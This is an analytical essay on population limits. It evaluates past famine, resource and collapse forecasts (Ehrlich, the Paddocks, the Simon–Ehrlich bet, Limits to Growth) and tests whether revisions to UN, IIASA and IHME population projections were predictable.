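A shrinking stock is necessary for the overshoot reading but does not prove it, since the town might build a desalination plant before the wells run dry. We could tell the two readings apart by what happens when people stop drawing on the stock. If the world largely gave up fossil fuels and stopped depleting its groundwater, and more than 8 billion people still lived as well as before, a limit of 2.5 billion would be wrong as a statement about what the Earth can support, though it could still be defensible as a limit under the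 technology of 2026. If harvests and living standards fell as the stocks ran down, and no substitute made up the loss, the overshoot reading would be right.

Cafaro cites a 2023 assessment which found that humanity had crossed six of nine "planetary boundaries", which are proposed safe limits on climate change, freshwater use, nitrogen pollution and other pressures. These measurements are better evidence of environmental strain than a headcount. But according to UNEP, the scientists who proposed the boundaries set them at the cautious end of the range of uncertainty, so crossing one means that risk is growing, not that a resource has run out. Converting the boundaries into a number of people also requires assumptions about how those people live.

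A fall in world population would not settle the question either. The UN expects low birth rates to cause a slow decline after the 2080s, which could happen whether the limit is 5 billion or 50 billion. A decline would be evidence of overshoot only if shortages caused it, for example by raising death rates where food or water had run short.

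## Forecasts of famine, scarcity and collapse

Several well-known forecasters predicted that population growth and limited supplies of food or minerals would cause famines, price rises or collapse, and gave dates for them.

The argument goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus, who reasoned in 1798 that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best rise by the same amount every 25 years. After 225 years, the population would be 512 times as large and the food supply 10 times as large. A population cannot outgrow its food supply for long, so Malthus concluded that misery or restraint would always hold population down. According to Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, Malthus thought that efforts to grow more food would only continue the cycle of famine and poverty.

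World population has grown about eightfold since 1798, so even a tenfold rise in food would have been enough. Malthus did not foresee that well-fed people would choose to have so few children. Famine was probably not the main check on population before his time either. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) cites historians who think everyday malnutrition and disease killed more people in the long run. Malthus gave no date, so his forecast is harder to score than those of his successors.

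### Two forecasts of mass starvation

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted food crises in several poor countries by 1975. *A Matter of Fertility*, the statistician Trumbo's review of the book, sets out their reasoning. The hungry countries would be unable to pay for imports, and only the United States would give them wheat. It would not have enough for everyone, so it would have to choose which countries to feed. The Paddocks put India in the group that "Can't Be Saved" and recommended food for Pakistan.

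Trumbo found the central theme plausible but criticised the statistics. The Paddocks' graph of food production per person fluctuated up to 1965 and then plunged, and they did not justify the plunge. They also assumed that Canada, Australia and Argentina would keep withholding their surpluses during a worldwide famine.

The biologist Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, made similar claims and gave numbers. The 1971 revision of the book contains three that can be scored:

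- At least ten million people, most of them children, would starve to death in each year of the 1970s.
- Hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s and 1980s, "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".
- Nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

The predicted dates of famine had already begun to change. The 1968 edition of Ehrlich's book placed the famines in the 1970s alone, as quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary in a libertarian magazine. In January 1970, The Milwaukee Journal's *World Faces Big Famine, Expert Says* (1970) reported William Paddock as saying famines would come "sooner or later". Paddock and Paddock's *Time of Famines* (1976), a new edition of the brothers' book, dropped the year from the title.

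### How many people starved

The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists every known famine since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. The table adds up these death estimates by decade, spreading each famine's deaths evenly over the years it lasted.

| Period | Deaths in great famines |
|---|---|
| 1940s | about 25 million |
| 1950s and 1960s | 37 million |
| 1970s | 3.8 million |
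| 1980s | 1.6 million |
| 1990s | 0.9 million |
| 2000s | 0.5 million |
| 2010s | 1.1 million |

Ehrlich forecast at least 100 million famine deaths in the 1970s, 26 times the number in the table. Famine deaths fell steeply when he expected them to rise sharply, largely because China had no repeat of the Great Leap Forward famine of 1958–62.

These estimates are rough. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) warns that the methods used for African famines from the 1970s to the 1990s were often no better than those of a century earlier. However, for the forecast to have been correct, researchers would have to have missed some 96 million deaths in the 1970s. According to Our World in Data, better calculations usually lower a famine's estimated death toll.

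The Paddocks' weaker claim, that several countries would have food crises by 1975, was correct. Famine struck Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh between 1969 and 1974. But they chose the wrong countries. Bangladesh, where 1.5 million people died, had been part of Pakistan, which they had hoped to save. India had a severe drought in 1972–73, and Econlib (2014), an economics website, cites an estimate of 100,000 excess deaths from it. By the 1990s, according to *India's Conquest of Famine* (2026), India was refusing American food aid and had become a donor.

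The causes of the famines are also evidence against the theory. In Bangladesh, food prices soared even though the amount of food available per person had not fallen much. Floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then created one. The Foundation attributes most of the other large death tolls of the decade to war or government policy, above all in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge.

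Farmers now produce over a third more calories per person each day than in the 1960s, according to Reason. Reason also compares the 37% of people in developing countries who were undernourished in 1969–71 with 8.2% in 2024, but the second figure is for the whole world, so the comparison slightly overstates the decline. If nearly all undernourished people live in developing countries, the rate there is closer to 10%.

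In contrast, the population half of these forecasts was fairly accurate. Ehrlich gave a doubling time of about 35 years, which meant that world population would grow from 3.7 billion in 1970 to 7.4 billion in 2005. The actual number was about 6.6 billion, so he was 12% too high. Paddock told his Milwaukee audience in 1970 that the world could not double its farm output in 26 years, the time in which the populations of Africa and Latin America were doubling. He may have been right about farm output, since the world cereal harvest grew by only about three-quarters by 1996. But he was comparing world food production with population growth in the fastest-growing regions, and world population grew by less than 60% over the same period.

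### Ehrlich's defence

In *The Population Explosion* (1990), Paul and Anne Ehrlich argued that the predicted famines had occurred. They wrote that at least 200 million people, mostly children, had died of hunger and hunger-related diseases since 1968. That is about nine million a year, close to the ten million Paul Ehrlich had predicted.

This count includes deaths from chronic undernourishment, many of which occur outside famines, and one can reasonably object that the table above omits them. But chronic hunger was also killing huge numbers of children before 1968, so a count of later deaths alone cannot show that anything got worse.

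Ehrlich's forecast of a rising death rate gets around this problem because it covers deaths from every cause. If ten million more people a year had died in a world of 4 billion, the death rate would have risen by:

10 million / 4,000 million = 2.5 per thousand

The death rate would have risen from 12 per thousand in 1968 to about 14.5. Instead it fell to about 9 by 1990 and was 8 in 2023. A young population can have a low death rate even when living conditions are poor, but life expectancy, which does not depend on age structure, also rose, from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023.

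Ehrlich's wording rules out another defence, that warnings like his prompted the action that prevented the famines, because he wrote that no crash programme could prevent them. The timing does not fit either, since the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had been developing high-yielding wheat since the 1940s and Indian farmers were sowing it by the mid-1960s. India's 1968 wheat harvest was about a third larger than any earlier one, and farmers had planted that crop before the book came out.

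In a 2009 essay, *The Population Bomb Revisited*, the Ehrlichs said that using scenarios had been a tactical error because readers took them for predictions. This is fair for the imagined futures later in the book, but it does not apply to the statements scored here, which Ehrlich made outright in the prologue and first chapter. The essay also called the book "much too optimistic" about the future, citing dangers such as climate change. Those dangers may be serious, but the book's main forecast was of mass starvation within twenty years.

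### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Ehrlich once said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. The economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, responded by offering to bet on the price of any raw material. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and in September 1980 they notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If it cost less, Ehrlich would.

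In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The price of the basket had therefore fallen 58%, to $423.93, in a decade when world population grew by more than 800 million.

Simon had the riskier side of the bet, because metal prices could rise without limit but could not fall below zero. But he was lucky that the bet started in 1980, when prices were high and a recession was about to reduce demand. Tin fell especially far after 1985, when an international cartel that had propped up its price collapsed.

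Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60% of the time. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or Insight?*, found that Simon would have won most of the time, but they measured how long an average worker had to work to buy the metals, not the metals' inflation-adjusted prices. If metal prices outpace inflation by 1% a year and wages outpace it by 2%, the metals cost more in real terms but take less work to buy.

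The 60% figure is also less informative because the ten-year periods overlap. Those starting in 1950 and 1951, for example, share nine years, so about a hundred overlapping periods contain only ten or eleven separate decades. If each bet were a coin toss, Ehrlich would win at least six of ten separate decades 38% of the time.

The 1980 bet should change opinions only moderately. Suppose Simon had a 70% chance of winning if his theory was right and a 30% chance if Ehrlich's was. His win then multiplies the odds in favour of his theory by 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3, so someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give Simon's a 70% probability. The result refutes the idea that rapid population growth must raise metal prices within a decade, but it is only weak evidence about the next century or about food.

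### How World3 produces a collapse

The Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople and scholars, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972) from Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study used a computer model called World3 to simulate how population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another from 1900 to 2100.

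The collapse in its "standard run" starts when extracting resources takes up a growing share of industrial capital. In the model, extraction takes 5% of that capital until 40% of the original stock has gone, 10% when half has gone and 50% when 70% has gone. Industry then has too little left to replace worn-out machinery, so output falls. Farms get less fertiliser and hospitals fewer supplies, and eventually the death rate rises. Momentum and other delays keep population growing for some time after output turns down, which produces the overshoot.

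More resources postpone the crisis by less than one might expect. The standard run starts with enough for about 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 4% a year (a made-up rate), the time until extraction costs began to rise would be:

ln(1 + 0.04 × 0.4 × 250) / 0.04 = 40 years, or 2010

With twice the resources, it would be:

ln(1 + 0.04 × 0.4 × 500) / 0.04 = 55 years, or 2025

When the modellers doubled the resources, the population still collapsed, but pollution became the main cause. In other runs, they added better technology or assumed that people limited both family size and industrial output. Only runs with these limits avoided a collapse.

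*The Limits to Growth* said that if growth trends continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, and that the most probable result was a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry. Reason's description of the book as projecting "imminent economic collapse" is therefore wrong. The 1992 date for running out of oil, which critics have called a prediction, comes from a table showing how long *known* reserves would last if use kept growing. The same table gave 50 years for reserves five times as large. The book omitted the vertical scales from its graphs and said that the graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year.

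### Comparing World3 with the data

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, tested three of the runs against data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. His 2014 update, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, reached the same conclusion. Newspapers reported such findings as evidence that the world was on course for collapse.

However, the standard run had not begun to collapse by 2000. Until extraction costs start to rise, a world with the standard stock of resources behaves almost identically to one with twice as much, which in the example above takes forty years. If two runs fit the data equally well, the data cannot make one more likely than the other. Similarly, the American censuses up to 1850 fitted a population limit of 210 million about as well as no limit at all.

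Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, added the run with doubled resources, which Turner had not tested. This run and the advanced-technology run fitted best, and the standard run was no longer in the top two. Growth stops soon in both, but only the doubled-resources run ends in what Herrington calls a collapse. She noted that the four runs often still differed only slightly and would diverge much more after 2020.

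Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of Limits to Growth*, adjusted the model's settings to match the historical data better. The recalibrated model still produced a collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later than before. This shows that settings that match the past can lead to a collapse, but not that other models, with cheaper substitutes for scarce resources, would match it less well.

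Defenders of World3 reply that matching thirty years of data is an achievement for a model built in 1972, and that the data did count against the run in which humanity deliberately stopped growing. Both points are true, but the second mainly confirms the undisputed fact that governments did not adopt the policies assumed in that run. Defenders also argue that, because of delays in the system, people who wait for the downturn before believing the model will have waited too long. That is a reason to take precautions even if collapse is unlikely, but it isn't evidence that collapse is more likely.

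In the standard run, according to Turner, industrial output per person begins a sharp decline around 2015, death rates rise from 2020, and population falls after about 2030. World manufacturing output per person was higher in 2023 than in 2015. The death rate rose during the Covid-19 pandemic but had dropped back by 2023. The first of these forecasts was therefore wrong, and the second probably was too. The recalibrated version, which puts the decline within about a decade of 2023, cannot yet be judged.

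### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Optimistic forecasts about food and resources have also failed, in one case leading to famine. During the Great Leap Forward, China's leaders believed inflated harvest reports and set a grain target of 525 million tonnes for 1959. The target was partly propaganda, but officials took grain from villages as if the surplus were real. Farmers harvested about 170 million tonnes. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts deaths from the famine at about 30 million, and the Foundation's table gives 36 million.

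In 1969 a US government commission on marine policy thought the world's seafood catch could grow to at least 400 million tonnes a year. The catch from wild marine fisheries levelled off at roughly 80 million tonnes in the late 1980s, despite larger fleets and better equipment.

Oil forecasters have erred in both directions. In March 1999, when a barrel cost around $10, *The Economist* suggested that the price might fall to $5. By the end of the year it was about $25. In 2005, when oil was at $65, the banker Matthew Simmons bet that the price would average at least $200 in 2010, measured in 2005 dollars, but it averaged $71.

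In the early 2000s some people hoped that famine could soon be eliminated, and the World Peace Foundation considers that hope justified by the trend at the time. Wars have since caused new famines in Yemen, Ethiopia and Sudan, among other countries, and the Foundation finds that about as many people died of famine in the latest five years of its data as in all of 1990–2000. Our World in Data still thinks famines as deadly as the worst of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries are unlikely to return. Famines killed over a million people between 2020 and 2023, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, but none came close to the worst earlier famines, which killed many millions. Our World in Data's forecast has held so far, though it depends heavily on how much war there is.

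## Whether revisions to population forecasts are predictable

We can't check a forecast of world population in 2100 for another three-quarters of a century, but the UN has already revised its forecast for that year many times, and we can test whether those revisions were predictable. If outsiders could have predicted them, the forecasters were not making full use of what they knew.

### Why a good forecast changes unpredictably

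Suppose a made-up country will have 60 million people in 2050 if its fertility recovers and 50 million if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks these equally likely forecasts the average, 55 million. Next year's census will either raise the chance of a recovery to 80%, which makes the forecast 58 million, or lower it to 20%, which makes it 52 million. The two census results must be equally likely, because otherwise the chance of a recovery would not be 50% today. The expected revision is therefore:

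0.5 × (+3 million) + 0.5 × (−3 million) = 0

The general argument has the same form. Let X be the population on some future date, I(t) everything the forecaster knows at time t, and F(t) the forecast, meaning the average value of X given that knowledge:

F(t) = E[X | I(t)]

When the forecaster learns more, the forecast becomes F(t+1). Seen from time t, the average of all the forecasts that could follow is simply today's forecast (mathematicians call this the law of iterated expectations). So:

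E[F(t+1) − F(t) | I(t)] = F(t) − F(t) = 0

A forecaster already knows the past revisions, so they should not help predict the next one. Economists call a forecast that meets this condition weakly efficient.

The direction of a revision can still be easy to guess. Suppose the census has a 90% chance of pointing to a recovery. Today's chance of a recovery is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and the forecast is 57.4 million. Nine times in ten the forecaster will raise it by 0.6 million, and one time in ten she will cut it by 5.4 million, so the average revision is still zero. Counting rises and cuts is therefore only a rough test, although it does prevent one huge revision from dominating the result.

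Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned the principle into a regression that predicts each revision from the one before it:

revision(t) = α + β × revision(t−1) + random error

For an efficient forecaster, α and β are both zero. A positive β means forecasters respond to news too slowly. If β is 0.5 and they cut a forecast by 100 million, the expected further cuts are 50 million, 25 million and so on, which total another 100 million. Nordhaus tested forecasts of economic output, energy use and oil prices, and found that revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones in fifty of fifty-one tests.

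Some forecasters in other fields have made less predictable revisions. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, studied about seventy British fund managers who forecast inflation for seven dates, updating their forecast for each date monthly for two years. The forecasts were too high on average, and systematically so for six of the seven dates, but the revisions showed no clear pattern. Bakhshi and colleagues point out that even an efficient forecaster can be systematically wrong about any one date, since a single late shock makes every earlier forecast wrong in the same direction. They therefore judge efficiency by averages over many dates, but few dates are available for population forecasts.

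### The UN's figures for 2050 and 2100

The table shows the UN's medium projection for each date, in billions, as each edition first published it. The figures for 2050 up to the 2002 edition come from the United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980*, a table of its own past projections. The regular editions reached 2050 from 1994 and 2100 from 2010. (A few revisions differ by 0.01 from the rounded figures beside them.)

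| Edition | 2050 | Revision | 2100 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 9.83 | | | |
| 1996 | 9.37 | −0.46 | | |
| 1998 | 8.91 | −0.46 | | |
| 2000 | 9.32 | +0.41 | | |
| 2002 | 8.92 | −0.40 | | |
| 2004 | 9.08 | +0.16 | | |
| 2006 | 9.19 | +0.12 | | |
| 2008 | 9.15 | −0.04 | | |
| 2010 | 9.31 | +0.16 | 10.12 | |
| 2012 | 9.55 | +0.24 | 10.85 | +0.73 |
| 2015 | 9.73 | +0.17 | 11.21 | +0.36 |
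| 2017 | 9.77 | +0.05 | 11.18 | −0.03 |
| 2019 | 9.74 | −0.04 | 10.88 | −0.31 |
| 2022 | 9.71 | −0.03 | 10.35 | −0.53 |
| 2024 | 9.66 | −0.05 | 10.18 | −0.17 |

The UN's revisions to its population forecast for 2100 look predictable. It raised the forecast twice and then cut it four times, so four of the last five revisions went in the same direction as the one before. Nordhaus's regression gives a β of 0.53, which would mean that about half of each revision carries over into the next.

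But seven forecasts give only six revisions and five pairs of consecutive revisions. If each revision were as likely to go up as down, whatever the last one did, at least four of the five pairs would match in direction 19% of the time. The regression is no more conclusive, because its 95% range for β, −0.18 to 1.24, includes both zero and values at which the UN would be responding to news extremely slowly.

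The longer series for 2050 has no such pattern. Seven of its thirteen pairs match, and β is −0.12, with a range from about −0.7 to 0.5. The four revisions between 1996 and 2002, all of 400 million or more, strongly influence that estimate. From the 2010 edition on, the 2050 figure also moved in runs, with four rises and then three cuts. Starting the series there can make the UN's revisions seem predictable, but there was no obvious reason to choose that starting point before seeing the table.

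This evidence is weak. If each revision had a 70% chance of repeating the direction of the last one, four matches in five would be 2.3 times as likely as if the chance were 50%, but seven in thirteen would be only about half as likely. The two results nearly cancel, and they are not independent, because the same news affects both series.

Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggested pooling several target dates when each has only a few forecasts. The UN's table also has figures for 2000 and 2025, which allow this:

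| Target year | Editions | Pairs of successive revisions | Pairs in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1957–1998 | 12 | 6 |
| 2025 | 1980–2002 | 9 | 5 |
| 2050 | 1994–2024 | 13 | 7 |
| 2100 | 2010–2024 | 5 | 4 |

In total, 22 of 39 pairs match, or 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Pooling helps less here than it did with inflation, because much of the same news affects forecasts for different target dates. Between 1992 and 1998, for example, the UN cut its forecasts for both 2000 and 2025.

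The UN lowered its projection for 2025 in four editions in a row, from 8.50 billion to 7.82 billion. The last figure was too low, since the world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025. Slow adjustment would have left it too high, although the run of cuts resembles slow adjustment. The 1980 edition had projected 8.19 billion, so the forecast became about 5% worse with eighteen more years of data. But the 1980 figure may have been partly luck, and one date cannot show whether the UN's errors shrink on average as the date approaches, as an efficient forecaster's should. Keilman's comparisons of successive editions are close to a test of this, and they found only small improvements after the 1963 forecast.

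The run of revisions that looks obvious in the table was not obvious to people following the forecasts at the time. Some critics expected the rises of the early 2010s to continue. *Population projections*, a critical article that discusses 2015 data, criticizes demographers for raising the figure for 2050 "each year for quite some time" and questions whether readers should now believe it. The UN raised its own figure once more, by 47 million, and then cut it three times. When the first cut came in 2019, The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts* called the new figures "especially surprising" because recent revisions had been upward.

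The starting point also matters when the UN reports its own changes. In 2024 the UN announced that its figure for 2100 had fallen 6% since June 2013, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024). The new figure was no lower than the one in the edition before the 2013 one, but it was a billion lower than the one in the 2015 edition.

### The chance of a peak this century

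The estimated chance that world population will peak rose from 30% to 80% within a decade, which John Wilmoth, the head of the UN Population Division, called "a major change" (Associated Press, *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*).

A probability can move too much as well as too predictably. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test for this. A person who learns from evidence should change her mind and become more certain at the same time, so someone who keeps changing her mind a great deal while remaining unsure is probably reacting to noise. The test uses two quantities:

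movement = the sum of the squared changes in the probability

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and it is zero when p is 0% or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For one step the proof is short. If the probability is p now and will be q next, the principle above gives E[q] = p, so:

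expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = (p − p²) − (p − E[q²]) = E[q²] − p²

Treated as one step from 30% to 80%, the UN's change gives:

movement = (0.80 − 0.30)² = 0.25

fall in uncertainty = 0.30 × 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.05

Movement was five times the fall in uncertainty, which looks like a serious failure. The intermediate editions reduce the difference. The 2015 edition put the chance that population would stop growing before 2100 at 23%, and the 2017 and 2019 editions put it at 27%. If we take 50% for the 2022 edition, total movement is:

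0.07² + 0.04² + 0² + 0.23² + 0.30² = 0.15

That is still three times the fall in uncertainty. The exact value for 2022 matters little, since any value between 27% and 80% gives a total between 0.15 and 0.29. The total is lower than for the single jump because two steps of 0.25 produce half as much squared movement as one step of 0.5.

However, the rule is about averages, so a perfectly rational forecaster can easily produce a history like this one. Suppose she starts at 30% and is waiting for evidence that will move her forecast to either 80% or zero. The chance of reaching 80% must be 3 in 8, because 3/8 × 80% = 30%.

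| Result of the evidence | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability rises to 80% | 3/8 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Probability falls to 0% | 5/8 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty, although movement in the first row is five times the fall. An efficient forecaster who starts at 30% can end up at 80% up to 37.5% of the time, so such a move does not prove irrationality.

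The UN's score also depends on what happens next. If the population peaks and the UN's probability goes from 80% to 100% in one further step, total movement, counting the changes in intermediate editions, will be 0.19 and the total fall in uncertainty will be 0.21, close to what the rule predicts. If the probability drops to zero instead, movement will be 0.79 and the fall in uncertainty will still be 0.21. A single probability that is still changing cannot show whether the UN overreacts. That would require dozens of such histories on different questions, most of them with known answers.

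The low starting figure became well known through *World population stabilization unlikely this century*, a 2014 paper in *Science* by Patrick Gerland and colleagues. They put the chance that the population would keep growing throughout the century at about 70%, mainly because they expected fertility to stay high in Africa. The Population Division let its staff take part but was not the paper's author. In 2020 Buettner called the title a bold statement and did not know whether it would hold up. By 2024 the Division's own odds contradicted the title. That doesn't make the paper wrong, since most of the century remains and the paper left a substantial chance, about 30%, that growth would end. But "unlikely" was a strong word for the title, especially as another group had published the opposite conclusion thirteen years earlier.

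### New data, new methods and corrected history

A UN revision combines new data on recent births and deaths with corrections to old population counts and changes in method. The net change can hide the effect of each. In a made-up example, the last edition projected 10.0 billion people. Correcting the starting population raises this to 10.1 billion, new birth figures lower it to 9.7 billion, and a new fertility model raises it to 10.2 billion. The published revision is +0.2 billion, although the new birth figures lowered the projection by 0.4 billion. Separating the effects requires running the old model on the new data before changing the model.

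The clearest sign of predictable revisions comes from corrected history. Of the seventeen changes that the National Research Council counted in the UN yearbooks' figure for the 1950 population, thirteen were upward. Coin tosses would give at least thirteen rises out of seventeen only about 2.5% of the time. Undercounting was a known problem in countries with poor records, so an outsider in the 1950s could reasonably have bet on further rises. The forecasts rose as well. Between the 1951 and 1957 editions, the projection for 1980 went from 3.28 billion to 4.22 billion, and Buettner attributes this mainly to better population data, especially for China, and less to higher assumed growth. (The seventeen changes are not fully independent, since one census can lead to several corrections.)

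Corrections to estimates for recent years can raise near-term forecasts while long-range forecasts fall. In *World population is growing faster than we thought*, O'Sullivan complains that headlines about the UN's 2022 edition reported a lower peak but ignored growth over the previous three years, which had been faster than the UN expected. *World population revised upwards again* makes the same complaint about the 2024 edition, which put the current population 43 million above the figure anticipated in 2022. Both articles appeared on the website of The Overpopulation Project, which wants a smaller population. The observation is correct, but 43 million is about 0.5% of the world total, less than the gap between the UN's and the US Census Bureau's estimates for 2023. This revision has little bearing on the forecasts for 2100, which differ between the two editions mostly because of fertility.

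Changes of method caused several of the largest revisions around 2000, and some were later reversed. According to the United Nations (2001), the 2000 edition raised the 2050 forecast by 413 million, partly by assuming higher future fertility. Two years later the UN cut the forecast by almost the same amount. The Population Reference Bureau (2003) attributes about half of that cut to more deaths, mostly from HIV, and the rest to fewer births.

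Both halves of the cut involved new models. The UN had changed its treatment of HIV in most editions since 1992. The 1994 edition assumed that no new infections would occur after 2010, while the 1996 edition assumed that infections would continue at half their peak rate. The 2002 edition used a much more detailed model based on the work of UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme. The 2008 edition took account of new treatments for the first time and lowered its estimates of how many people were infected in several countries. The treatments were new information, but the assumption that infections would stop in 2010 had been optimistic from the start, and an epidemiologist could have predicted the direction of the next correction.

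The 2002 edition lowered its fertility floor, the level at which it expected long declines to stop, from 2.1 children per woman to 1.85. Buettner describes this change as controversial, though critics had also objected to the old floor. In 2010 the UN returned to 2.1 when it switched to a statistical model. The floor almost entirely determines whether a projected population can peak. Pison (2019) explains that the UN's old assumption of 2.1 everywhere amounted to assuming that the world population would eventually stabilise. Such a model could not produce a sustained decline, whatever the birth figures were.

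For the same reason, the claim that the UN first projected a peak this century in 2022 is true only of its regular editions. The UN has also published occasional projections over longer periods. *Population to 2300*, the seventh of these, extends the 2002 edition and its lower floor. In its medium scenario, the population peaks at about 9.2 billion in 2075 and falls slightly to 9.1 billion in 2100. The long-range projections published in 1982 and 1992 had put the 2100 population at about 10.2 billion and 11.2 billion. Over four decades, the UN's figure for 2100 has gone up by a billion, down by two, up by two and down by one, and is now back where it was in 1982. These revisions look more like repeated changes of mind about where fertility will settle than like slow learning about the future.

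### Rival forecasts that moved the other way

In 2001 Wolfgang Lutz, Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov of IIASA published *The end of world population growth* in *Nature*. They estimated an 85% chance that the world's population would stop growing before 2100, and raised the estimate to 88% in 2008. Their forecasts assumed fertility would fall well below replacement in most of the world. The table gives the central figures from 2001 and from IIASA's later projections, made with partners in the Wittgenstein Centre.

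| Published | Peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 9.0 billion, around 2070 | 8.4 billion |
| 2014 | about 9.4 billion, around 2070 | 9.0 billion |
| 2018 | about 9.8 billion, in the 2070s | 9.5 billion |
| 2024 | about 10.1 billion, around 2080 | 9.9 billion |

All three of IIASA's revisions to its 2100 figure were upward, totalling 1.5 billion. Three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so this run alone, like the UN's, is little evidence that revisions are predictable. The revisions were upward partly because the early forecasts had the population growing too slowly. The 2001 forecast put the population in 2025 at 7.8 billion, about 5% too low and almost the same as the UN's figure from 1998. IIASA's conclusion that a peak was likely has held up better than the UN's estimate of a 30% chance, but its population totals needed larger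 corrections than the UN's over the same quarter of a century.

In IIASA's current central scenario, world population still peaks around 2080 and then falls 2.4% by 2100 (*What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?*, 2026). To extend this scenario to 2300, IIASA assumes fertility will converge on 1.75 children per woman, and it tests 1.5 and 2.0 as alternatives. Like the UN, IIASA has to choose a long-run level, and its present choice is slightly higher than the UN's average of 1.62 for countries whose fertility has recovered.

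Critics of IIASA's reliance on schooling question how much of the link between schooling and small families is causal. Where women stay in school longer, incomes, health services and ideas about family size usually change too. If schooling is partly a marker of those other changes, building schools faster will lower fertility by less than the projections imply. IIASA's demographers reply that women with more schooling have fewer children in almost every high-fertility country, and that leaving out such a consistent difference throws away information. The UN's model includes schooling only indirectly, through its effect on past fertility. Neither side can use the revision record as proof, because IIASA's totals rose and the UN's fell for several reasons.

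The two groups' forecasts together are better evidence of inefficiency than either series alone. In 2015 the UN expected 11.2 billion people in 2100, while IIASA's latest figure was 9.0 billion. The gap of 2.2 billion has since shrunk to about 0.3 billion, because the UN cut its figure by a billion and IIASA raised its own by almost as much. The average of the two earlier figures, 10.1 billion, lies between the ones they publish now. Each group knew the other's forecast and had access to much the same data. If each had given the other's forecast some weight, both would have needed much smaller revisions. The same applies to the chance of a peak, which the UN put at 30% and IIASA at 88%. If the UN had started from the average of 59%, it would have had to move only 21 points to reach its present 80%.

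This convergence also calls for caution because it is a single case and easy to pick out afterwards. Two forecasts can also agree and both be wrong. IHME's first forecast, in 2020, had population peaking at 9.7 billion in 2064 and falling to 8.8 billion by 2100, about 2 billion below the UN's figure at the time, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections* reported. The UN has since moved about a third of the way towards IHME's figure, while IIASA has moved away from it.

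IHME's history is too short to test whether its revisions are predictable, but its fertility forecasts can be compared. In 2020 it forecast a world rate of 1.66 children per woman in 2100, and in 2024 it lowered this to 1.59, moving further from the other two groups' forecasts. The demographers Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomáš Sobotka criticised the 2020 forecast soon after it appeared, questioning its assumptions about fertility, mortality and migration. One difficulty is that it uses access to contraception as a driver of fertility. IHME measures this as the share of women wanting to avoid pregnancy who use a modern method. This measure can help to explain unwanted births, but it is much less useful for predicting how many children women will want in 2080. Different assumptions about that number account for most of the difference between the forecasts that far ahead.

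The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the UN's next edition, now due in 2027, to have lower figures, though not as low as those in the UN's low-fertility scenario. Its *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) notes that China had 5.6 births per thousand people in 2025, compared with the 6.2 the UN had projected, and that the country's population was 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 forecast.

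A cut in 2027 would not by itself show that the UN was slow, because nobody had the 2025 birth figures in July 2024. The principle rules out only revisions that could have been predicted from what the UN knew when it published. A fairer test would be to rerun the 2024 projection using only births registered by the middle of that year. If most of the cut appeared in the rerun, the UN would have had the information and failed to use it. The simple count of directions will still be inconclusive. With another cut, five of the six pairs for 2100 would match, and coin tosses would produce at least five matches 11% of the time.

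## Whether stated uncertainty ranges contain the outcome

Until 2014, the UN's official projections did not include probabilities. The only guide to how wrong the medium variant might be was the range between the low and high variants, which subtract or add half a child per woman in every country. In the 1998 edition, that range for 2050 was 7.3 to 10.7 billion people, with a medium figure of 8.9 billion.

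The UN adds up every country's high variant to get the world's, so the world reaches its high variant only if fertility is half a child above the medium variant in nearly every country at once. The half-child rule therefore means something different for the world than for a single country, and no single probability would have been right for both.

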